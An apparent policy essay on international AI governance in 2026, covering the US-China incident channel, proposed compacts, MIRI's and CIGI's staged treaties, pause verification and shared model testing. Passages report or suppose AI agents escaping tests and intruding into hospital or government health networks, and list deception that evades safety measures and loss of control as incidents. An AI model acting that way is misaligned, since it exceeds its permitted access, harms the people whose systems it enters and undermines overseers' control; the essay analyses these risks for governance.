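In a speech reported on 11 November by Sputnik's *美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话* (2026), Bessent said the channel would let either side promptly warn the other about serious AI incidents. He said the dialogue was meant to protect both countries from risks and prevent misunderstandings. He also wanted the talks to cover checks on advanced systems before release and human authority over important decisions. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that China's public summary mentioned neither subject.

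By 17 November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, what would count as a reportable incident or what should happen after a warning. EconoTimes cites Christopher LaRoche, who wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. If an American company's AI agent escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese hospital network, a quick call could stop Beijing from treating the intrusion as an act of the US government. But the call would work only if the American official on duty knew that the event was serious enough to report and the Chinese official knew whether to believe the explanation.

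Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026). They discussed superintelligence without defining it. A day later, Bessent said they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. The military agreement goes further than the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons, but "involved" is vague. It could describe an officer who chooses every target or one who approves a list that a machine has drawn up.

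Trump agreed to these guardrails at the same summit where he rejected global rules. The two positions are consistent if he mainly objects to rules that a wider group would write. That would be bad for the UN and the middle powers, but it would leave more room for agreement with China than his public statements suggest.

The talks did not settle the dispute over technology. The United States tightened its restrictions on exports of advanced AI chips to China just before the Shenzhen meeting. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists those curbs and an unfinished tariff deal among the main threats to the détente. After the September summit, Ian Bremmer, a political scientist who runs a risk consultancy, had argued in the video *The world isn't governing AI fast enough* (2026) that the two countries seemed to be heading for confrontation on AI. The later agreements count against the strongest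 version of that view, but they have not yet required either government to delay a model, share a secret or report a failure.

### Beginning with the risks both powers fear

The Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank in Mumbai, has proposed a way to fill in what the two governments left open. Its report, *The Essential Convergence* (2026), calls for a Global Compact on Extreme AI Risks that would leave most AI regulation to individual countries. The group launched the report in Geneva on 6 July, the day the Global Dialogue opened.

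*The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an article from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, describes a compact that would begin with four dangers: AI-driven cyberattacks, help with biological or chemical weapons, large-scale manipulation of people, and loss of human control over autonomous systems. Governments would then use computing power to identify the models that need attention, have those models tested before deployment, and require companies to report serious incidents within about 72 hours.

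The case for starting with these measures is that governments have already begun to adopt them separately. The evidence that they have is uneven for the United States and China, the two countries that matter most to the argument.

| Instrument | Evidence from the United States | Evidence from China |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | A discussion draft of a bill in Congress | A special tier in a framework from TC260, a national standards committee |
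| Testing before deployment | Voluntary early access under the June executive order | A framework by the Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI, with TC260 standards pointing the same way |
| Incident reporting | State laws in California and New York | Frameworks that require rapid reporting of serious incidents |

Of the American measures, only the state laws on incidents impose a duty. The executive order is weaker evidence for testing than GCSP suggests. Brookings notes that the order does not directly mention testing and gives no purpose for the 30-day period beyond deciding whether a model is covered. American and Chinese officials clearly have similar concerns, but they have not agreed to take the same measures in response.

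#### The compute threshold

The threshold would lie between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ floating-point operations (FLOPs), the arithmetic steps a computer performs while training a model. Its advantages are that a developer knows roughly how much computing it will use before training starts, and that officials can apply the number without agreeing on what intelligence is.

However, the upper end of the proposed band is ten times the lower end, so a model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ operations would exceed the threshold in a country that chose the bottom of the band but not in one that chose the top. The two powers would have to agree on a single figure before the threshold could trigger any joint action.

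Better training methods cause a deeper problem because they let developers reach the same level of ability with less computing power. If the computing power needed fell to a third of the previous year's amount each year, then after two years a model trained with about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations would match one that had needed 10²⁶, but would fall well below the threshold. The Strategic Foresight Group expects governments to review the threshold as algorithms improve, but every review would reopen the negotiation between Washington and Beijing.

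GCSP would pair the compute threshold with "demonstrated capabilities well beyond the prior state of the art". If a model had to meet both conditions, the rule would cover the first company to reach a dangerous capability but could miss the second, because its model would no longer be well beyond the state of the art. A safer rule would cover any model that either exceeded the compute threshold or showed dangerous capabilities in testing.

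#### The list of risks

Manipulation may not belong among the four risks, because officials in Washington and Beijing would disagree about which campaigns are manipulation and which are ordinary politics. Governments find it easier to agree that nobody should use AI to make a pathogen. *New Report Finds Emerging AI Safety Convergence* (2026), an announcement by ICT4Peace, a Swiss foundation that co-hosted the launch, describes the compact as having minimum safeguards against only two ultimate dangers, weapons of mass destruction and irreversible loss of control. A separate ICT4Peace (2026) paper proposes a binding core that covers loss of control and the misuse of AI for biological, cyber or military harm, but not manipulation. The proposal follows the response to the 2008 financial crisis, when governments agreed on shared standards for the banks whose failure would endanger everyone and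 left the rest of banking regulation to each country.

The shorter list is the better starting point. It leaves out a subject that many governments care about, but they can take that up in forums where agreement between the United States and China matters less.

#### From three instruments to five institutions

The full compact is more ambitious than its three instruments. Founding Fuel's *Why AI Needs a New Safety Architecture* (2026) describes its five pillars: an accord on unacceptable uses, a protocol of common standards, an exchange for incident reports, an international insurance facility, and a "two-key" system under which the most dangerous scientific models would need approval from an independent body as well as the developer.

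The last pillar conflicts with current American policy, since a second key is a form of preclearance, which the June order rejects. The insurance facility would need reliable estimates of very rare disasters, which insurers do not have. The Strategic Foresight Group presents the five pillars as one system in which each supports the others, which makes it harder to drop the ones a major power refuses. Because the proposal depends on starting small, it would help if it said which pillar comes first.

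Incident reporting is the obvious candidate because the two governments have already agreed on a channel but have not decided what to report through it. GCSP's definition of an incident includes stolen model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), autonomous cyberattacks that cause harm, failed biological safeguards, deception that gets around safety measures, and significant loss of control. It also includes "behaviors outside intended limits", which would cover thousands of trivial faults and should probably be removed. Officials on both sides could use the rest as a first draft. A 72-hour deadline suits a company reporting to its regulator, but the channel would need a much shorter one for warnings between nuclear powers.

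### Whether the two leaders have to go first

The argument that the United States and China must set the agenda rests mainly on their control of frontier AI development. If both stayed out of a limit on training, it would not cover most of the computing power that could be used to break it. The participants at Brookings doubted that the UN General Assembly would achieve much of substance unless the two countries cooperated on specific issues, and they agreed that American engagement would improve any forum's chances. Thomas Greminger, the director of GCSP, made a broader version of this point at the launch in Geneva, saying that the key was to get "enough influential stakeholders pulling in the same direction", according to ICT4Peace.

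The bilateral talks have also moved quickly. Within a week in September, officials from the two countries held their first AI dialogue of the year and their leaders agreed on a channel. Two governments can do this more easily than 193, and no others need to be present for a warning meant to prevent a war between the two.

However, an agenda that suits the two leaders leaves out much that matters to other countries. Computing power and training for poorer countries are not among the topics Bessent listed for the talks, and the two powers offer them through rival coalitions instead. Incidents can also harm countries that have no part in the channel. EconoTimes reports that one of OpenAI's models entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during an internal exercise in June 2026. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed records tied to individual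 patients. A call from Washington to Beijing would not have helped Australia, which needed the warning. The case is a practical reason to agree with Guterres, who said in Shanghai that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies".

Waiting for the two leaders is also dangerous because it would give each of them a permanent veto. Either could hold up the work by staying away, or demand a concession on chips or tariffs in return for attending. In August 2022, for example, China cancelled several military talks with the United States and suspended cooperation on climate change after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. The AI dialogue began inside the trade consultations, and the current trade truce expires in January 2027. The leaders agreed in Shenzhen to maintain it, but a plan that needed their AI dialogue to succeed first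 would stop whenever the trade talks did.

Other governments can also write a text that the United States and China later join. Both countries signed the Bletchley declaration in 2023, although Britain had chosen the subject and the guests, and neither blocked the UN resolution that created the Global Dialogue. Other governments set the agenda in both cases, but neither text required the two countries to change what their companies did. There is not yet a comparable case involving a binding limit on frontier models.

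The Strategic Foresight Group thinks importing countries could bring one about. It distinguishes "supply-side" rules, which bind developers, from "demand-side" rules, which set conditions for using a model in a given market. Brazil or South Africa could refuse to buy systems without a safety certificate, regardless of California law. Speakers at the launch added minerals to the list of bargaining tools. The United States and China have both courted Kazakhstan, which suggests that some suppliers have bargaining power. But the Group's summary describes what such countries could do together, and so far they have joined rival coalitions instead of coordinating their conditions.

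The evidence therefore supports only the claim that some parts of a plan depend on the United States and China. The two countries have to agree before anyone can verify a limit on training inside their laboratories, and only they can run a hotline between themselves. Others can define an incident first. The governments and companies that signed the Paris declaration have already recognised the value of a common classification. If they finish a short list of incident types before the channel between the United States and China has one, American and Chinese officials could copy it without joining any agreement.

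## Treaties built in stages

Agreeing on a shared list of incident types would commit the United States and China to very little. Two groups of researchers have designed AI treaties that begin with such small agreements, which help prepare for more demanding ones. The group at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, decided what the treaty must ultimately become and then worked out the steps to get there. The group at Canada's Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI) wants governments to agree on aims and procedures and settle the rest as they learn more.

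### A halt to superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a treaty to stop anyone from building superintelligence until researchers know how to do it safely, which could take decades. The treaty defines superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. MIRI released the draft in November 2025, and it appeared in conference proceedings in July 2026.

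The draft limits the number of operations a developer may use to train a model:

- **Below 10²²:** developers need no permission.
- **From 10²² to 10²⁴:** developers must report the training run in advance, open their code and data to inspectors, and get written approval from American and Chinese officials on site.
- **Above 10²⁴:** training is illegal.
- **Models that already exist:** further training is illegal above 10²³ operations.

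Nobody could enforce these limits if developers could run large data centres in private, so the draft also restricts hardware. Any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a facility open to inspection. Sixteen H100s at full speed would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, while a cluster of 100,000 would pass 10²⁴ in under three hours. Inspectors could therefore leave small users alone. The timetable needs work because the treaty text gives governments 120 days to find and consolidate every covered cluster, but an appendix allows up to two years for the smallest ones.

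The ban is strict. The Strategic Foresight Group's proposed threshold for extra scrutiny is a hundred times higher, and by mid-2025 developers had already trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations. People could keep using those models, and officials could exempt work in areas such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

### Six stages

Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to accept all this at once. In an appendix they describe a possible route, which they call "a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation".

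| Stage | What governments do | What this makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundations | The United States and China renounce first use of AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, begin tracking chips and fund research on verification | Each side has its own figures to compare with the other's declarations |
| 2. Communication | They open secure channels, exchange confidential yearly reports on major AI systems and data centres, and give notice of large training runs | Negotiators know roughly what a limit would cover, and other countries can copy the reports |
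| 3. Limits | They negotiate the training ban, chip controls and research restrictions, and test ways to check how chips are used | Governments can sign a ban they know how to verify |
| 4. Agreement | They bring the full treaty into force | Researchers and governments gain time |
| 5. Preparation | Researchers work on making superintelligence safe, while governments deal with risks such as misuse and concentrated power | Governments can judge whether to resume development |
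| 6. Resumption | Developers build superintelligence with the new safeguards | |

Some stages have to follow others for technical reasons. Inspectors cannot check what a chip is doing until they know where it is, so tracking has to come before monitoring, and monitoring before any limit that rivals would trust. Research on verification also needs to start early. Scher and colleagues estimate that it will take another two to five years to develop secure mechanisms in chips that would let inspectors monitor the chips remotely. Until then, inspectors would need physical access to the chips.

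Other links are diplomatic, and governments can change their order. The incident channel that the United States and China agreed on in September 2026 belongs in stage two, but it apparently came without any joint commitment to track chips. A hotline can work even if neither side has counted its chips, but a yearly declaration of data centres is worth much less if the other side has no figures to check it against.

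The United States and China have to join first. They would be the only initial members of the council that runs the treaty, and each would have a veto. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but nobody else did, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up. The two countries would therefore have to bring in other countries, first by offering access to AI infrastructure and then, if that failed, by imposing sanctions. Those countries could suggest amendments but not vote on them.

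*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same training limits but a council of 15. Five seats would go to the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten to elected members from different regions. Most decisions would need only a majority, so the United States or China could lose a vote about its own laboratories. Both could accept the two-member council more easily, though it would be harder to justify to other countries.

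### A process first, then a protocol on safety

*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) starts from uncertainty about how quickly AI will advance and how dangerous it will be. It proposes that governments first agree on a broad objective, "beneficial, safe and inclusive" AI for all humanity, and on principles such as keeping restrictions proportionate to risk. They would also set up a regular meeting of all member states (a Conference of the Parties) and procedures for reviewing progress and settling disputes. Later protocols would create most other institutions, so that arguments about them did not delay the convention.

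The paper lists nine possible subjects for protocols, including access to AI tools, military use and the sharing of economic gains. Public safety would be an early priority because catastrophic harm might be only a few years away and every society has an interest in preventing it. Cass-Beggs and colleagues add that governments can work on other subjects at the same time. That would make the order easier to accept for the many governments that told the UN they ranked capacity above safety.

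The safety protocol would sort AI systems into four tiers. Systems that pose negligible global risk would need no common rules. Those that pose manageable risk would need a licence, which national authorities could issue under a common standard. Only a joint international laboratory could develop systems in the next tier, to avoid competition that tempts companies or countries to cut corners. Nobody could develop a system that poses unacceptable risk until better safeguards existed. A core group of countries could adopt the protocol first, but it would eventually have to apply everywhere.

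How much the protocol restricted would depend on how AI and safety research progressed. If AI advanced slowly and safety research went well, national rules would cover nearly everything and the joint laboratory would have little to do. If AI advanced quickly and nobody could control it reliably, many of the most advanced systems would be off limits to individual companies and governments, and even the joint laboratory would not train the most powerful ones.

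CIGI published the paper in 2024, before the UN summit that September. Its authors called their recommendations preliminary and hoped that the AI summits and UN consultations would take them up. The proposal seems to have remained at the discussion stage. The UN instead created the Global Dialogue, which does not negotiate treaties. The Council of Europe's framework convention is a separate treaty that lets each country decide how to apply it to private companies.

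### Two kinds of open question

A government that joins MIRI's process knows from the start that it leads to a halt, and each early step is useful mainly because it makes the halt easier to verify. Under CIGI's convention, governments agree to take part in decisions whose outcome nobody yet knows. This makes signing easier but gives them less reason to prepare for strict limits.

However, MIRI's plan is vague about how the halt would end. One possible condition is that alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably pursue the aims people intend, has built a record of success over several years. Another is that experts agree the methods would work on superintelligence. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed arms-control and environmental treaties, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Paris Agreement, and found none that specifies when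 it would end altogether. Finke recommends a fixed period of restraint, after which an organisation founded at the start would set the conditions for resuming development. This borrows from each design, because states would know what they were giving up at first but would leave the later conditions to the organisation.

Finke and the MIRI drafters also disagree about how easily a country should be able to leave. Finke recommends four months' notice, partly because the fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about that long, and members would need time to respond if a rival outside the agreement started building. The MIRI draft requires 12 months' notice, and the departing country would have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters. These terms would make it harder to leave and start racing, but they might also lead a government that was unsure about the risks to refuse to join.

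### A country that accepts monitoring but refuses a cap

Suppose a country with large data centres lets inspectors count its chips and gives notice of its biggest training runs, but will not accept any limit on them. American policy is somewhat similar, since the US government asks companies for early access to their models but rejects mandatory licensing.

Under MIRI's plan, the country could take part in stages one and two and in the verification trials of stage three. If it were the United States or China, the plan would stall before stage four, because the council needs both to agree. The other members could proceed without a smaller country, but it would lose access to AI chips, as would all non-members. If there were credible evidence that a state was trying to develop superintelligence, the draft would allow members to respond with sanctions, cyber operations and, as a last resort,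 military strikes. Having cooperated with inspectors would not give the country partial membership.

If a treaty begins with monitoring and adds a cap later, a government that refuses the cap will already have told its rivals where its data centres are. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) cites the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to check compliance can itself threaten a country's security. A government that expects to refuse the cap therefore has a reason to refuse the monitoring too.

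Under CIGI's convention, the same country could sign the main text, attend the Conference of the Parties and join a protocol on access. The dispute would come later, over the safety protocol. The country could probably accept licences, which allow development to continue, but it would object to handing work to a joint laboratory or stopping it altogether. It might stay out of that protocol, or it could sign and then argue that none of its models belonged in the upper tiers. The second response would be harder to deal with, because the science of assessing AI risks is still too weak to settle the argument.

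If both processes stalled in this way, MIRI's would leave behind more of practical value, including an inventory of chips and tested inspection methods. CIGI's would keep the country in the discussion and might win its cooperation on other subjects, but it might have produced no new information about what was happening in its data centres.

### Political will

Neither group claims that governments are ready. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) wrote in the published version that the political will for their agreement did not yet exist. They argue that governments can take the less demanding steps now and the more demanding ones as concern grows. MIRI's *Summary* adds that political will can appear suddenly, for example after a near miss or a surge of public support for regulation.

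Events in 2026 partly support them. The September call and the incident channel between the United States and China both came within three months of the attack on Hugging Face, but neither included a limit on training. An alarming incident can evidently speed up the early stages, but none has yet produced the later ones.

Cass-Beggs and colleagues expect political polarisation and rivalry between states to make agreement difficult. But they argue that AI is dangerous enough to give every government a reason to cooperate, and that surveys show public support for reducing the risks. They also cite the American and Chinese signatures on the Bletchley declaration, which are weak evidence that the two countries would agree to a binding protocol.

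A proposal posted on an online forum in 2026 would use pressure to make up for a lack of political will. France, the UK and the EU would start an open coalition for shared control of AI. Eventually an international organisation would concentrate most advanced computing power in a few monitored sites, and a minority of member states, perhaps 30 per cent, could switch off a dangerous project. Meanwhile, European governments would warn the leading powers that building certain systems outside the arrangement could bring retaliation, starting with measures such as trade restrictions and escalating, in the extreme, to missile strikes on data centres. Middle powers could begin without Washington or Beijing. But threatening to bomb an ally's data centres would probably destroy the trust that shared control needs, and the proposal's author is unsure whether the approach would do more good than harm.

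### The cost of restraint

Scher and colleagues accept that a halt would have major drawbacks. The world would go without useful new AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections might expose secrets, and companies and financial markets would lose money. They argue that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction would justify a halt, and that people could still use existing models and develop narrow applications. The argument is strong if the risk is close to that high. A government that thinks the risk is far lower, or that expects new AI to save many lives, has much less reason to accept decades of delay.

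CIGI's tiers make restraint less of a burden when the risk is low. They help less if AI advances quickly and nobody can control it, because the strictest tiers would then cover the most valuable systems. In that case the convention could be almost as burdensome as MIRI's halt.

Verification also costs money, and Gan's economic model shows how this could limit the length of a pause. In the model, two countries stop advancing their AI, and each watches for a secret restart by the other. At the start of Gan's example, the weaker country is six months behind and would need 12 months to catch up. Both countries keep adding computing power, so after two years the weaker country would need less than six months. With less time to respond, the stronger country must monitor more closely, which costs more. After about 19 months, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is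 worth to at least one side.

Halving the cost of monitoring extends the pause to nearly 32 months, while doubling it makes voluntary cooperation unworkable from the start. If both sides also carry out verified safety research, the pause can last about 25 months at the original cost. Gan chose the inputs for illustration, so these figures are not forecasts. But they show why the verification research in MIRI's first three stages matters, since cheaper inspection could determine how long the halt in stage four lasts.

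Even 32 months is far shorter than the halt MIRI has in mind, and shorter than the five-year pause in "Plan A", a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project in which the United States and China stop frontier development from 2035 to 2040. Slower growth in computing power would help, and MIRI's draft would at least put chip production under supervision. Scher and colleagues also considered dismantling existing chips and the factories that make them. They think a country might then need a decade or more to rebuild enough capacity to cheat, but they chose the milder controls as a compromise between safety and what governments might accept.

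### Thresholds that age

Better training methods would weaken both MIRI's limit and the Strategic Foresight Group's threshold. To leave a margin for this, Scher and colleagues set MIRI's limit slightly below the level used for leading models in August 2025. They would also restrict research that makes training more efficient, but they admit that further advances could still make the agreement less effective.

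In an emergency, the head of the treaty's technical body could lower a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it. Either government could let it lapse by withholding approval if the lower limit would hurt its companies.

The research restrictions would be harder to verify than the limits on large data centres. MIRI would rely on whistleblowers, intelligence services and interviews with researchers, and argues that this is feasible because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) uses MIRI's agreement as its model for studying the problem, but leaves open which research governments should restrict. Governments would have to decide that before inspectors could know what to ask about.

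CIGI's tiers depend on assessed risk, so they would not become obsolete if dangerous models came to need less computing power. A scientific commission would update its assessments as technology changed, and regulators would use the most cautious estimates when scientists disagreed. But Cass-Beggs and colleagues acknowledge that the methods for assessing risk are still at an early stage. They cite nuclear plants, where regulators typically require the yearly chance of severe core damage to be below one in 10,000. Nuclear engineers can draw on decades of data about equipment failures, while nobody has comparable data for an AI model that does not yet exist. MIRI's crude number would be easier to enforce in the first few years, but CIGI's tiers would be better in the long run if the science improved.

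### When the early stages become the last

A government can take credit for a hotline or a set of principles and then stop. MIRI's appendix sets no dates and does not oblige countries to move from one stage to the next. Scher and colleagues defend gradual steps because they are closer to how governments have negotiated arms control, but they do not explain how to keep countries from stopping permanently at stage two. They do warn about the risks of waiting, because chips will spread and secret facilities may become more common.

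The companion draft on the book's website goes further and advises against taking smaller steps first. It argues that the situation is already out of hand and may not become much clearer before it is too late. It adds that MIRI's governance team is working on gradual proposals in case governments prefer them, so the six stages look more like a concession to politics than the institute's first choice. Making the early measures temporary could reduce the danger. For example, the yearly reports in stage two could expire after three years unless the two governments had begun negotiating limits. But a failed negotiation would then end the reports as well.

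CIGI's answer is for governments to adopt the convention and its first protocol as soon as possible. Villalobos and Maas (2024), in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, had suggested a firmer safeguard, a hybrid convention that includes specific obligations from the start on matters where states already agree. This would probably slow the first negotiation, but useful obligations would be in force even if no protocol followed, as can happen with framework treaties. Incident reporting, which appears in both the September call and the Paris declaration, could be one such obligation.

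## Coordination through many bodies without a master plan

Countries can also start sharing incident reports without a convention. In November 1988 the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from computer to computer, disrupted large parts of the internet, and the people running the affected networks had no organised way to warn one another. A coordination centre opened soon afterwards at Carnegie Mellon University, but it did not become a world authority. Companies, universities and governments set up their own response teams, and in 1990 the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams began helping them exchange information across borders.

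Komaitis used this history in October 2026 to argue against the new global institution that the Norwegian and Finnish call had suggested exploring. He agrees with the call that testing before release should be mandatory. But too few organisations can test a frontier model independently, so governments depend on the companies they regulate for their evidence. He wants countries to build their own testing expertise and then connect it.

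There is also a political argument for starting this way. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) warns that rapid progress on global governance may become feasible only after a crisis. If that is right, governments will enter the crisis with only the testing capacity they have already built.

### How the internet manages without one authority

The Internet Engineering Task Force and the five regional address registries work alongside the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a California non-profit that coordinates domain names. An email from Nairobi to Oslo may cross a dozen networks under different owners and laws, and it arrives because they all use the same addressing rules.

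Almost anyone can propose a change to one of the Task Force's standards. The author posts a draft, and a working group debates it, mostly on a public mailing list. The group's chairs judge whether there is "rough consensus", without a formal vote. If a steering group approves the text, the Task Force publishes it as a numbered document, but nobody has to use it. Engineers finished the main specification for IPv6, a new address system, in 1998, and still only about half of Google's users connect over it.

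The process is less open in practice than on paper. *Transnational Digital Public Infrastructure, Tech Governance, and Industrial Policy* says that large technology companies have outsized power in the internet's standards bodies. They can pay engineers to follow the debates for years, and a standard that the main browser makers ignore will not be widely adopted. The internet is also more centralised than the analogy suggests. It has one master list of top-level domains, and the US government oversaw the list's management by contract until 2016.

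According to an article in Communications of the ACM, AI doesn't yet have a body that works like the Task Force. Komaitis does not want to copy the internet's institutions, because a few companies have far more control over AI than any company had over the early internet. He sees the network of government testing institutes as the nearest equivalent to the response teams. He wants a test in London to be comparable with one in Nairobi, which he says would require common standards, secure ways to share sensitive findings, controlled access to models, and accreditation to show that an institute can handle them safely.

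### Different rules with the same purpose

Turobov (2026), in *Beyond the AI arms race*, argues that governments can cooperate without adopting the same rules, as long as their rules achieve the same result. He and his colleagues at Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy analysed 1,041 policy documents from international bodies including the UN, NATO, ASEAN and the African Union. The bodies disagreed about methods but had similar priorities, such as data protection, accountability for automated decisions and help for workers, a pattern Turobov calls functional equivalence. The researchers had expected the documents to divide along geopolitical lines.

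Turobov's main example is transparency. APEC economies rely on officials to review AI-assisted decisions. ASEAN wants people to know when AI has affected a decision about them, while the African Union wants explanations that make sense in the local culture. The G20 relies on shared principles. Turobov concludes that all four approaches let people examine, contest and correct AI decisions.

Agreement on functions is enough for countries to start cooperating, but before a regulator relies on another country's decisions, it needs evidence of how that country's rules work in practice. Policy documents are good evidence of what governments want, but they can't show whether the results are the same, and ASEAN's guide to AI governance is voluntary. If a bank tells a customer that AI helped to reject her loan application, she knows there is something to contest, but she may not learn the reason or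 have anyone to appeal to. An official can also approve a decision without the customer hearing about it.

Turobov is more convincing on the influence of conveners. ASEAN cooperates with the United States on interoperable standards, engages with China's Global AI Governance Initiative and works with India on infrastructure and skills, without having to endorse any one country's approach. None of its members leads in frontier AI, but all three powers have to deal with the group on a timetable and agenda that its members help to set. ASEAN would probably lose some of that influence if governments moved the main discussion into a single UN plan. Its influence is limited, though, because hosting a meeting does not give anyone the power to delay a model's release in another country.

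### Three layers for different questions

Stauffacher (2026), in *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, thinks the usual mistake is to try to govern "AI" as a whole. His paper for ICT4Peace divides the work into three layers:

- **A binding core** would cover loss of control and the most dangerous kinds of misuse.
- **Voluntary technical cooperation** would cover test methods, incident formats, model documentation and mutual recognition. The testing institutes, the OECD and the ITU would do most of this work.
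- **National discretion** would cover everything else, including content rules, data policy, government purchasing and industrial strategy.

Stauffacher's layers would divide up the package in Camelli and de Mooij's roadmap. Frontier testing would fall partly in the core and partly in the technical layer, where regulatory interoperability also belongs. Election safeguards and public-sector guidelines would stay with national governments, so a dispute about them could not hold up a common form for reporting incidents. Stauffacher compares differences in the national layer to federalism, in which governments can learn from one another's results, and does not count them as fragmentation.

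Stauffacher's proposal still has a short sequence. Technical cooperation would start immediately, while governments negotiated the binding core together with access to computing power and open models. He models this bargain on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which promised peaceful nuclear technology to countries that gave up nuclear weapons. Many developing countries think the nuclear powers did not keep that promise, so he wants funding for access to arrive early.

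He would hold the negotiation in the Global Dialogue and have the Scientific Panel review the threshold for the core. Both bodies would need new mandates, partly because his core includes military misuse. The layers can also overlap. Stauffacher reports that attacks on data centres in the Gulf in June 2026 disrupted banking and transport in neighbouring countries that had no part in the conflict. His scheme treats where a government hosts its data as a national decision, but the consequences of that decision crossed borders.

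### One test for three countries

Suppose three countries have different rules for AI models that can break into computer systems: Canada requires a test before any frontier model goes on sale, Singapore requires one only for models its government buys, and Kenya requires one only for models used in banks and hospitals. A developer wants to sell its model in all three countries and have it tested only once. Singapore's institute gives the model 100 hacking tasks, and it completes 83.

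The countries also disagree about how capable a model must be before its developer has to add safeguards. Kenya's limit is 70 per cent, Canada's is 85 and Singapore's is 90. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, an ISED guide by the Canadian AI Safety Institute, uses the same score to explain margins of error. A model that got 83 out of 100 could be expected to score between 74 and 89 per cent if evaluators repeated the test with similar questions.

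Kenya therefore requires the safeguards because even 74 is above its limit, while Singapore does not because 89 is below its limit. Canada cannot tell and asks for a longer test. If the model kept scoring 83 per cent, evaluators would need roughly 1,400 tasks to be reasonably confident that its true score was below 85. Each government has used Singapore's result without changing its own law.

For this to work, the test methods have to match. Canada, Kenya and Singapore belong to the network of testing institutes, now called NAAIMES, which published its first joint guidance in July 2026. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises evaluators to use the same scoring criteria and graders whenever they compare models. The prompts can differ if the aim is to find out the most a model can do, because wording that works well for one model may hide another's abilities.

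The evaluators also need enough access. If the developer let Singapore test only the public version, with its safeguards on, Canada would learn little about what a thief could do with a stolen copy. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from a group of testing organisations, says evaluators should have the same access as a company's highly privileged employees. It also says they should be independent of the company, free to publish and protected from retaliation, and that each company should admit more than one evaluating organisation.

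Finally, each report has to contain the same basic information. ISED recommends that evaluators state the test's purpose and method, the model's version and settings, the limits of the result and any conflict of interest. The version matters because the developer may update the model a week after the test. Singapore could publish the score but send details of a successful attack only to the developer and the other two institutes.

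| Part of the process | What must be common | What can differ |
|---|---|---|
| Test | Tasks, scoring rules and graders | Prompts suited to each model, extra tests in local languages |
| Access | Minimum access and independence for evaluators | Whether a law or a contract guarantees them |
| Report | Purpose, method, model version, margin of error, conflicts of interest | Language, layout and extra detail |
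| Decision | Nothing | Who must take the test, the limit and the penalty |

Governments already do something similar with chemicals. Since 1981, OECD members have had to accept one another's safety data from laboratories that followed agreed methods and standards of practice, but each country still decides which chemicals to allow. This system required a binding OECD decision, and even mutual recognition needs an organisation to maintain the list of accepted methods.

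The common methods for AI are much less complete. The NAAIMES guidance covers only existing automated tests, mostly of what models can do. It leaves out attempts to break a model's safeguards, studies of whether a model helps people carry out harmful tasks, and most of the special problems of testing AI agents. An attack by an agent was the kind of incident that prompted the September call, so the three countries would themselves have to agree on how to test agents. They could start from *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), which describes a joint exercise by the network that tested agents for fraud and leaks of sensitive information in nine languages. The exercise mainly aimed to find problems with the methods rather than to rank the models. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the network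 will now give particular attention to agents.

### Rivals who gain by breaking ranks

The internet analogy is weakest on incentives. A network operator that invents its own protocol loses contact with other networks, so it has a selfish reason to follow the common standard. But an AI developer that skips a safety test may reach the market sooner.

Suppose two developers each gain 3 if both delay their models for testing, and 2 if neither does. If only one delays, it gains 1 and its rival gains 4. Each gains more by skipping the test, whatever the other does, even though both gain more if both test than if neither does. Employees of frontier AI companies described a real version of this problem in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter about slowing down automated AI research, where they wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

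Importing countries can change these incentives by setting conditions for sale. If Canada, Kenya and Singapore all refuse untested models, a developer that skips the test loses three markets, and a common test becomes convenient, much like a common protocol. The network model therefore suits product tests. However, market access has much less effect on training and internal use, and China is not among the network's ten members.

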